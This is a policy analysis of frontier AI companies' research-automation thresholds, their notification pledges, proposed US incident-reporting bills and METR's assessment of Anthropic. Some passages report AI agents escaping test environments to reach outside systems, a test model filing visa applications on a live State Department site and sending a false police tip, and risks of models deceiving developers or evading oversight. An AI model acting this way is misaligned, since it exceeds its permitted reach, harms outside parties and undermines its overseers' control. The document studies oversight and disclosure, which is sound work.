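Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold that can be met in either of two ways. The first is that models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of the human cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The pace must be twice what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.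 Doubling the pace is a demanding test because it squares the yearly gain. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two levels for automated AI research. A model reaches the lower level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, though the company gives no number for "substantially". It reaches the higher level when it can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Earlier "alert thresholds" are meant to flag a model that might reach one of these levels before its next full assessment. The company may use evidence of its own research progress, as well as test results, to judge how close a model is to a level.

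The *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy and one of two overlapping OpenAI documents, sets High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and the company can sustain that pace for several months.

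OpenAI's other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It places self-improvement under loss of control, which has three tiers. A Tier 2 model performs about as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. Read literally, this would leave out a model that did excellent research and never tried to hide anything, even though such a model could still speed up progress.

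### What happens inside the company

Anthropic's ambitious plans for when it reaches its threshold include unconventional security projects, logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble, and regular tests of whether its models have acquired unwanted goals. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had already launched the security projects, without waiting for the threshold.

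The clearest effect of crossing the threshold is more outside scrutiny. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits important evidence, at least one outside reviewer must see the full text and comment publicly. Crossing the threshold also activates promises to delay development, but only under certain conditions involving competitors.

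Google DeepMind requires tighter security and a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) for a model at either level. It requires this before external release and before high-risk internal use, which it says includes automating AI research. Covering internal use is a strength, because research automation happens mostly inside companies. Further development does not require a safety case, however, and company bodies decide whether the case is good enough. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several of the April changes but criticised this reliance on internal judgement.

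OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A critic's essay, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI defines neither the safeguards Critical would require nor what would make a research scientist "superhuman". The essay also points out that, in OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. CAISI, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, had taken part in the biological and cyber tests, so the government had some evidence of its own on those subjects but depended on OpenAI for evidence on self-improvement.

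### Whom they would tell, and when

Google DeepMind currently comes closest to promising to notify governments. If a model reaches one of the company's critical levels and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company says it will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where sharing would make frontier AI safer. The information may include the model's characteristics, test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. Google DeepMind does not specify an agency, a country or a deadline.

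The word "unmitigated" greatly narrows the pledge. If a model automated an entire research team but Google DeepMind judged its own safeguards adequate, the condition for notice would not be met. Those safeguards mainly address theft or misuse of the model and misbehaviour by it. They would do little about progress too fast for society to adapt to, which is one of the main reasons a government would want a warning.

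OpenAI has promised to check, after an incident, whether the law requires a report and, if so, to send one to "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines". It also considers whether other outreach is advisable. The governance framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk is that a model escapes oversight. So if OpenAI reached a new tier of self-improvement internally without an incident, it could do so without having to notify any government under this framework.

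Anthropic has come closest to a plain promise. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, the company said it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than ASL-2, its basic level of protection. It also expected to share test results with the government if it kept such a model for internal or limited use. The July 2026 version does not include the pledge. Anthropic probably dropped it in the complete rewrite of February 2026, since the change log lists no such removal in later updates.

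Anthropic's promise to notify a government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protections would have been a poor warning of research automation even if Anthropic had kept it. The company had already moved to the next protection level in May 2025 because of concerns about biological and chemical weapons, so a later notice would have been little evidence of whether a model could do research. Still, the promise used the word "will" and named a government, and Anthropic could have attached it to the research threshold instead of dropping it.

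Anthropic's current policy relies on publication. If the company determines that an internal model may pose research-automation risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days. Government officials can read that analysis, but the policy gives them no right to the unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic promises those to at least 200 employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. This matters because Anthropic redacted a lot from the public version of its August report.

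### When a threshold came near

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, a lower research threshold in its policy at the time. The threshold covered models able to fully automate entry-level AI research work. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It supplemented that judgement by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

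This is a good precedent for a warning system because Anthropic produced more evidence when it was uncertain whether it had reached the milestone. But the company both reported the evidence and judged it, and two weeks later it replaced the policy that contained the milestone.

By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of progress, though METR was less sure. In September Anthropic published the share of its research that Claude leads and encouraged competitors to release similar figures. *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, noted that the company had not said how close it was to fully autonomous improvement. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training its next model.

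On a plain reading, OpenAI's automated "research intern" looks close to the company's High level for self-improvement, since it does much of what a capable engineering assistant would do. OpenAI presented the intern as a research goal it had achieved. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated an upcoming model as Critical for its cyber capabilities, the first OpenAI model at that level in any category.

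OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a company can quickly disclose that a model may have reached a threshold when it wants to, without waiting for certainty. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this about a day later, saying it had reached the conclusion "last night", and confirmed the finding less than four weeks after that. Research automation is harder to judge, however, because the evidence includes the pace of work across a whole company as well as what one model can do in a test.

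### The disclosure record of the 2026 incidents

During 2026, AI agents at several companies left their test environments and reached outside systems. These incidents are another way to judge how quickly governments and the public hear about trouble, although escaping a test environment is different from automating research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the growing scrutiny of OpenAI and other developers that resulted.

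According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The company also set up monitoring that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

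There is no comparable timetable for telling a government. OpenAI's August account dates the Astra finding precisely but gives no date for OpenAI informing any government about the breach. Readers therefore can't calculate the time from discovery to official notice, which is the interval that matters most to a warning system.

Other cases have only partial dates. Anthropic's September account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, records that between 30 July and 9 September the company disclosed four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute ran the test itself in July and published its investigation in October, so the government body's involvement did not depend on a company's promise to report. Companies sometimes tell a government first. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI told US officials about newly found weaknesses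 in cryptography before they told the public.

### How long the pledges last

A company can end a voluntary promise by removing it from its policy document. Anthropic publishes changes to its policy on or before the day they take effect, so it need not give advance warning. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its governance framework within 30 days of making them, so outsiders may learn of a change afterwards. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and expects it to change substantially.

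Anthropic has had a research threshold since October 2024 but has changed it repeatedly. It split the threshold in two in March 2025, replaced it in February 2026, and revised the wording in April and July. The February wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could have meant either doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic said that it meant capabilities. If it had meant productivity, the fourfold gain in output that staff reported in the March poll would have been well above the threshold.

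The July revision addressed another ambiguity. If AI only makes up for slowing progress from other sources, so that the overall pace stays the same, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even if progress would be far slower without AI. This is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but a government watching only that threshold could miss how far research had come to depend on AI. Both revisions favoured the reading that is harder to meet. Anthropic says they were attempts to express what it had meant all along, and that the threshold has been difficult to pin down.

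The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Under version 2.2 of its policy, if Anthropic could not put in place the security a model required, it would pause training of models at least as capable as that one. The policy already allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, but Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

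Anthropic now argues that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped could lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Its current policy promises delay in two cases. The first is if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the research threshold. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model or soon will is containing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. Otherwise, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing.

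Critics accept that competition is a real problem, but many think Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that it was easy to think the company had bound itself. A critic replied in the comments that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the commitment was binding. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

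*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more sympathetic. GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow. It values the new reports but worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Fortune (2025) had already reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another company had released a similar one.

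A company that must stop work when it crosses a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that it has not crossed it. Without the pause commitment, the company may be more willing to report honestly, but its report no longer guarantees that it will act, so more of the response falls to governments.

### What the companies want from the law

The companies themselves say that voluntary policies are not enough. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Until then, OpenAI will support state laws. It also calls for a legal duty to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement, which goes further than its own frameworks. Public tracking would give officials a trend to follow, but it would not require a company to alert them when it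 reaches a particular level.

In its safety policy, Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must analyse their risks and whether their arguments for safety are good enough. Countries would harmonise their standards so that developers did not gain by moving to the most lenient country. Officials or auditors would then routinely see the evidence, including evidence about research automation. Anthropic also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible, but the policy does not define any.

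Google DeepMind recommends exceptional security for models that can automate a research team, but says the whole frontier AI field must adopt it, because one company's precautions achieve little if others don't match them. Reporting to governments has the same weakness, because if only the most forthcoming company reports, a government may know nothing about a rival that is further ahead.

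## What would a legal duty to notify require?

A company can drop a voluntary pledge at any time, so some US lawmakers and advocacy groups want the law to require notice. Such a law would have to specify which companies must report, what event triggers a report, how soon it is due, which office receives it and what the government may do with it. The triggering event is the hardest of these to define, because research automation builds up over months inside a company that is trying to achieve it. Reporting rules usually cover accidents and break-ins, which are unwanted and happen on a particular day.

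### What current law leaves out

US law does not generally require AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or an alarming new capability before it causes concrete harm, according to *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data. Neither rule applies when a model only makes research faster.

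California's SB 53 comes closer. Merken and Scarcella report that it makes AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue publish how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help someone build a bioweapon. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, such as harm from a catastrophic risk or a model dangerously deceiving its developer. New York's RAISE Act has a similar focus. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for reports of serious incidents, which it defines by harms such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure. None of the three treats a rise in research automation as a reportable incident. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but it doesn't specify how to measure automation.

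The White House has recently pushed for faster disclosure. In October, Anthropic revealed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary guidance (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The guidance covers near misses and "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Agents that do research because staff told them to are following instructions, so a company could automate a whole research team without having a control incident.

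### Four proposals

Three bills in the U.S. Congress and a blueprint from an advocacy group would go further. The House bills are the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which is the broadest of the three and has sponsors from both parties. The Senate bill is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, S. 4656, from Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published the blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August.

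| | H.R. 9477 | S. 4656 | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers designated by the Commerce Department | Suppliers of frontier models to the Defense Department | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers at 10^26 operations that spend at least $100 million a year on training |
| Research automation | Reportable if shown "when unprompted" | Reportable if materially concerning and not already disclosed | Not a listed incident | Quarterly figures and notice of material changes |
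| Deadline | 7 days | 7 days | 72 hours for listed incidents | Four business days for a material change |
| Recipient | Commerce | Defense | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | A federal regulator |
| Use against the developer | Mostly prohibited | No prohibition in the reporting section | No prohibition in the reporting section | Allowed, but no penalty for truthful disclosure alone |

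### Which companies would report

Moran's bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set thresholds, based on capability or other factors, and to designate the models and developers that meet them. The department must give particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable. This lets coverage change as the technology does, but it is somewhat circular, because officials may need the reports to find out which models can do those things.

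A compute threshold is easier to apply, but ARI acknowledges that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. It therefore wants the regulator to review the figure on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a test of capability. The FRONTIER Act allows the Commerce Department to raise its compute threshold but not to lower it, which is poorly suited to automated research. If progress reached Davidson's danger threshold, the compute needed for a given capability would fall eightfold in a year, so matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25. The leading developers would probably still use enough compute to exceed the Act's threshold, but companies close behind them might not.

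Gillibrand's bill would have the Defense Department put a reporting clause in its contracts with frontier AI suppliers. The clause would apply to any model the supplier develops, including those it never sells to the department, which is unusually good coverage of internal models. But a developer with no defence contract would have no duty to report, so one that stopped selling to the military would also stop reporting.

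### What "when unprompted" would exclude

Under Moran's bill, a developer must report evidence that a covered model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI development. The duty applies only if the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

A prompt is an instruction to a model. If an engineer tells an agent to look for a cheaper training method and the agent finds one two days later, the engineer prompted that work, so on a literal reading the clause would not cover it, however much of it the company's agents did. The clause probably would not cover the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that Claude was completing in August under high-level supervision either. It would cover an agent that started improving AI systems without being asked, which would be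 alarming but is not how companies automate research.

"Unprompted" could be read more generously to mean without step-by-step guidance. The clause would then cover a model that received a broad goal and worked out the rest. But the neighbouring clauses on cyberattacks and weapons require developers to report dangerous capabilities whether or not anyone prompted the model. Courts usually assume that lawmakers who put a word in one clause and leave it out of the next did so on purpose. A company's lawyers could therefore reasonably advise that research directed by staff does not have to be reported.

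The sponsor's explanation doesn't settle whether the bill would cover automated AI research. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, mentions systems that accelerate their own development, but describes the missing mechanism as a way to learn "when something goes wrong". That suggests a law about malfunctions, whereas part of the danger of automating research arises when it works as intended.

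Commerce could close the gap by rule, because the bill lets it add other capabilities and incidents related to serious harm. Congress could close it sooner by deleting the two words. But models at the leading companies already speed up research materially, so after the deletion each company would probably file a notice soon after the rules took effect and then have to file only supplements to it. The government would learn that automation had begun, which it already knows. The clause would need separate levels to provide warning of a doubled pace of research or of AI that could replace whole teams.

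### The military bill and the FRONTIER Act

The equivalent clause in Gillibrand's bill is better. It requires contractors to report materially concerning behaviour, including materially increased capability for "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems", whether or not staff gave the instruction. Because the clause refers to increased capability, contractors might have to report each large increase, not only the first, although the exemption for behaviour already disclosed to the department could weaken this requirement.

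The reports would go to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The White House task force has put Emil Michael, who now holds that post, in charge of designing its own process for incident reports. From the Under Secretary, the reports would go to offices including the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and Cyber Command, and the armed services committees in Congress would be notified within seven days. The Commerce Department's CAISI, which tests frontier models, is not a listed recipient, though the Secretary of Defense could add it.

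The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident as unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer that automated its research without any of these happening would have no incident to report.

Another reporting requirement in the bill comes closer to covering automated AI research. Large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models at least every three months, unless the department agrees to a different schedule. But the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks, or a model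 evading control. Faster research doesn't meet that definition. A developer might discuss automation as something that makes loss of control more likely, but it could file an accurate summary every quarter without mentioning how much of its research AI does. The same bill would let Commerce order a halt to a model's development or internal use, but the department might lack the information that would lead it to consider doing so.

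States might not be able to fill the gap. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the bill would override state laws that impose new obligations on incident reporting.

### When the clock starts

A short reporting deadline helps only if the period starts early. The seven days in Moran's bill begin when the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that reportable activity has occurred. Commerce could shorten the period, and would have to require faster reports where serious harm was imminent or under way. Developers could file a report before they had all the facts and add to it later.

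Such a deadline would not make a company detect an incident sooner, as a case that Hoefer describes shows. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, but nearly all of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a seven-day rule would have made little difference.

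Companies are even more likely to be slow to notice research automation, because there may be no single event to find. METR's examination of Anthropic still left a wide range of plausible speedups. If a company has to notify the government only once it believes its automation has reached a reportable level, it also has a reason not to look too hard. The remedy is to require companies to measure automation regularly, whether or not they suspect it has reached that level.

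### Borrowing from company law

ARI models its proposal on securities regulation. US public companies file a financial report each quarter, on Form 10-Q, and report important events in between on Form 8-K. ARI would require AI developers to file a confidential report on research automation every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The extra report would also list any steps in the developer's safety framework that the change had activated.

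The two kinds of filing depend on each other. Regular figures give officials a baseline, so they can see a trend even if the company thinks nothing important has happened. The interim notice matters more as research speeds up, because if the pace doubles, the three months between reports contain as much progress as six months did before. A deadline of four business days looks achievable, since OpenAI disclosed its doubts about Astra faster than that, though that question was easier to judge.

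ARI wants the filings to rest on figures that an auditor can check. The main example is the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of research. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI work was worth, but only as a supplement. This is sensible because staff estimates of productivity are easy to inflate or play down. The regulator would still have to define which compute counts as autonomous work, and the definition could change the result substantially. Suppose a company uses 10 units of compute to run its agents and 90 on experiments, including 45 on experiments that the agents launch at the request of staff. Autonomous work takes 10% of the compute if only running the agents counts, and 55% if the experiments they launch count too. Unless the regulator fixes one method, figures from different companies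 will not be comparable.

Developers would also report on human review, including the share of AI outputs that a person has examined. ARI sets four conditions for meaningful oversight, which together ask whether people:

- can and do step in before the company uses an AI system's work in further research
- face a volume and speed of output that they can still properly assess
- have the information and resources to verify that the system is safe
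- keep material control over decisions that the system makes on its own

These conditions would cover cases where a reviewer approves thousands of changes without reading them. No other proposal discussed here tracks the loss of human control over ordinary research, as distinct from incidents in which control fails.

The comparison with securities law fails in one respect, which is how much the public can check. Investors, journalists and short sellers check a public company's filings for mistakes. Under ARI's plan, the public would see only summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus an annual report that combines the companies' data. The regulator would be responsible for nearly all the checking, and could examine a company's internal records or send in an accredited private examiner.

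### What the government could do with a notice

A company will write a more candid report if nobody can use it against the company. But the same protection can prevent any response to the report, and the proposals weigh these two effects differently.

Moran's bill favours candour by limiting how reports can be used. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, in court or in an administrative proceeding. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. There are three exceptions. Federal agencies could use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety; Commerce could use it to enforce the reporting duty itself; and the developer would remain liable for its conduct if the evidence came from another source.

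Suppose a notice revealed that a company had automated most of its research and that people now checked very little of it. Commerce could warn other federal agencies, share the report with the intelligence services and prepare defences. If it ordered the company to restore human review, the company would object that this was regulation. Commerce would have the stronger argument that it was preventing a risk, because the bill states that the prohibition does not limit the use of information for that purpose. But this exception only lets officials use what they have learned, so the power to issue the order would have to come from another law. A state government could not rely on the exception, because it covers only federal agencies.

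So a notice under this bill could set off an emergency response more easily than it could justify routine supervision, such as extra testing of one company's models. This is backwards for an escalation ladder, because the lower rungs are mostly routine supervision.

ARI protects the act of disclosure and leaves the government free to respond to what it learns. Developers would not be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, or for errors they corrected in good faith. Knowingly false statements and missing records would bring penalties. The regulator could use the information to demand more reporting, judge whether the company was following its own safety framework and write the next round of standards. This approach suits a system of triggers better, though a company that expects its figures to lead to tighter rules has some reason to choose flattering ones.

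### Cost, secrets and vague triggers

The usual objection to reporting duties is their cost, which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors say would fall on a few companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, lead sponsor Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, stresses that oversight would focus on the largest developers and most advanced models, with duties that depend on a developer's size. ARI likewise limits its plan to a handful of well-funded companies, and the plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Companies of that size are unlikely to find the cost of counting compute a serious obstacle. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish figures on how much of their work AI does. Measuring the quality of human review would take more effort.

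The risk to trade secrets is a stronger objection. A filing that showed how a company divides its compute, and which parts of its research it has automated, would help competitors and foreign spies. All the proposals provide some protection. Moran's bill exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests and preserves trade-secret rights, and the FRONTIER Act restricts access to officials who need to know. These measures protect better against lawful disclosure than against theft. The FRONTIER Act also lets any state attorney general opt in to receive incident reports, which could put copies in dozens of offices.

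Hoefer adds that a candid report records what failed and when engineers knew about it, information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Moran's ban on using reports as evidence addresses this concern directly. ARI's promise not to penalise truthful disclosure addresses only part of it, because companies could still be sued under state law.

The proposals do least to address vague triggers. Moran, Gillibrand and ARI all rely on the word "material" or "materially", and none of them attaches a number to it. Securities law uses the same word, but lawyers there have decades of court decisions and a test of whether a reasonable investor would care. Research automation has no equivalent. All three proposals leave the problem to an agency. Moran would have Commerce describe clearly what companies must report, Gillibrand would give the Defense Department 90 days to issue guidance with examples, and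 ARI would leave the details to later rules. ARI's plan would suffer least if the agency did the job badly, because the quarterly figures would arrive whether or not anyone thought a change was material.

A voluntary system would avoid much of the cost and some of the legal risk. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology collect voluntary reports of AI flaws and build a national database. This could help engineers learn from common failures, but it would be a weak early warning of automated research because the company furthest ahead may have the most reason not to report.

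### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. Gillibrand's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 2 June. According to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) page, Moran is the only sponsor of his bill, and the latest action was its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June. The FRONTIER Act went to the same committee and the House science committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page.

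The FRONTIER Act has had the most attention since. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee session in September to amend it and add language on containing AI systems. In mid-September the chair of Energy and Commerce, Brett Guthrie, would not commit to a date for a vote on the bipartisan proposal and said the vote might not come until 2027, according to *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026). By late November Obernolte and his Democratic co-sponsor Lori Trahan had released a revised outline, so the definitions in the July text may change. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the delay mainly to committees competing to lead. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January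 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

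## Who sets the milestones, and who certifies that one has been crossed?

Moran's bill would have the Commerce Department describe what developers must report, and leave each developer to judge whether its own models meet that description. Whether a company has crossed a milestone is a question of fact, though often a hard one, but setting the milestone is partly a value judgment, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what a warning should trigger.

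Anthropic sets its own milestones and decides for itself whether it has crossed them. Outsiders can't tell which ones it has crossed, and none of them has the authority to settle a disagreement about it. According to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company said in its stock market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, and METR thinks the July models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

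### Writing the milestone

Five kinds of body could do either job. These ratings are rough judgements:

| | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best, for its own models | Lowest | Days | Weak |
| Private auditor | Good, with full access | Depends on who pays and who controls access | Weeks to months | Weak without official accreditation |
| Government institute | Depends on budget and legal powers | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Weeks to months | Good, if a law assigns it the job |
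| Legislature | Low on technical detail | Fair, despite lobbying | Months to years | Highest within one country |
| International panel | Limited, as states and companies guard secrets | Good towards any one company or state | Slowest | Highest across countries |

Developers need to help draft the milestones because they know which measurements are possible. But a developer that writes its own milestone can reinterpret it, and Anthropic has twice clarified its threshold by choosing the reading that is harder to meet. A legislature has the best claim to decide which dangers matter and what should happen after a warning. It is poorly suited to setting numbers, though, because a figure such as a share of code can go out of date before Congress can amend the law.

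ARI's proposal divides the work sensibly. Congress would list automated AI research among the risks that every developer's safety framework must cover. Each developer would propose its own thresholds and say when it would notify the government, and a federal regulator would judge the result against minimum standards that it revised on a fixed cycle. The regulator could add risks to the list but not remove them, and no revision could reduce the public's margin of safety. These limits guard against lobbying, but they could also make it hard to raise a milestone that was set too low. And unless the minimum standards include a common definition of automated AI research, officials would have to compare companies that each defined it differently. Still, the plan would improve on current practice, in which, according to ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents model releases on unspecified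 criteria.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants CAISI to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities. It hopes concrete thresholds will help people who disagree about the future to compromise. This seems plausible, because someone who expects no acceleration loses little by accepting a rule that applies only if it happens. IFP also wants the United States and China to develop guidelines together, and national AI institutes to collaborate on theirs. An international panel would probably find it easier to adopt a definition that several countries already use than to invent one.

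### What METR did at Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the closest thing so far to an outside finding on research automation. The METR team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny, and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from inside its training runs, and data on compute, headcount and AI use. METR had more access than it expected, Brinsa reports, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, so it examined the company's records and ran no tests of its own.

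One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees. METR used these dates to place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. A government that counts from release dates would miss the unreleased models.

The central calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR got its estimate of 1.9 by comparing how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The 95% interval around that figure covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Changing those assumptions produces a much wider range of estimates. According to Brinsa, METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had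 also been fairly slow before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

METR therefore relied on more than the index, and not everyone on its team agreed that the pace had roughly doubled. The interviews gave mixed evidence that AI had caused the speedup. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

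Readers can check only part of this. Under the terms that METR published with the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A government deciding how much lead time it had would want that analysis more than almost anything else in the document.

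Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic does not want to help competitors, which is a reasonable ground for withholding the details from the public because faster rivals would add to the danger. But it does not justify withholding them from a government examiner bound by confidentiality.

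### An outsider whom the developer invites

Salvaggio says that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR has also partnered with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments, and says these companies have provided access and tokens.

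METR's record suggests that these ties have not made it deferential. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It agreed with the conclusion but said the evidence did not establish it. METR found that a staff survey was too small and poorly framed to reveal much, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In November METR contradicted the company again, suggesting that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "not yet" two.

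The terms of access have improved too. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of another part of its August risk report, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That month, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six people with nearly the same access to tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

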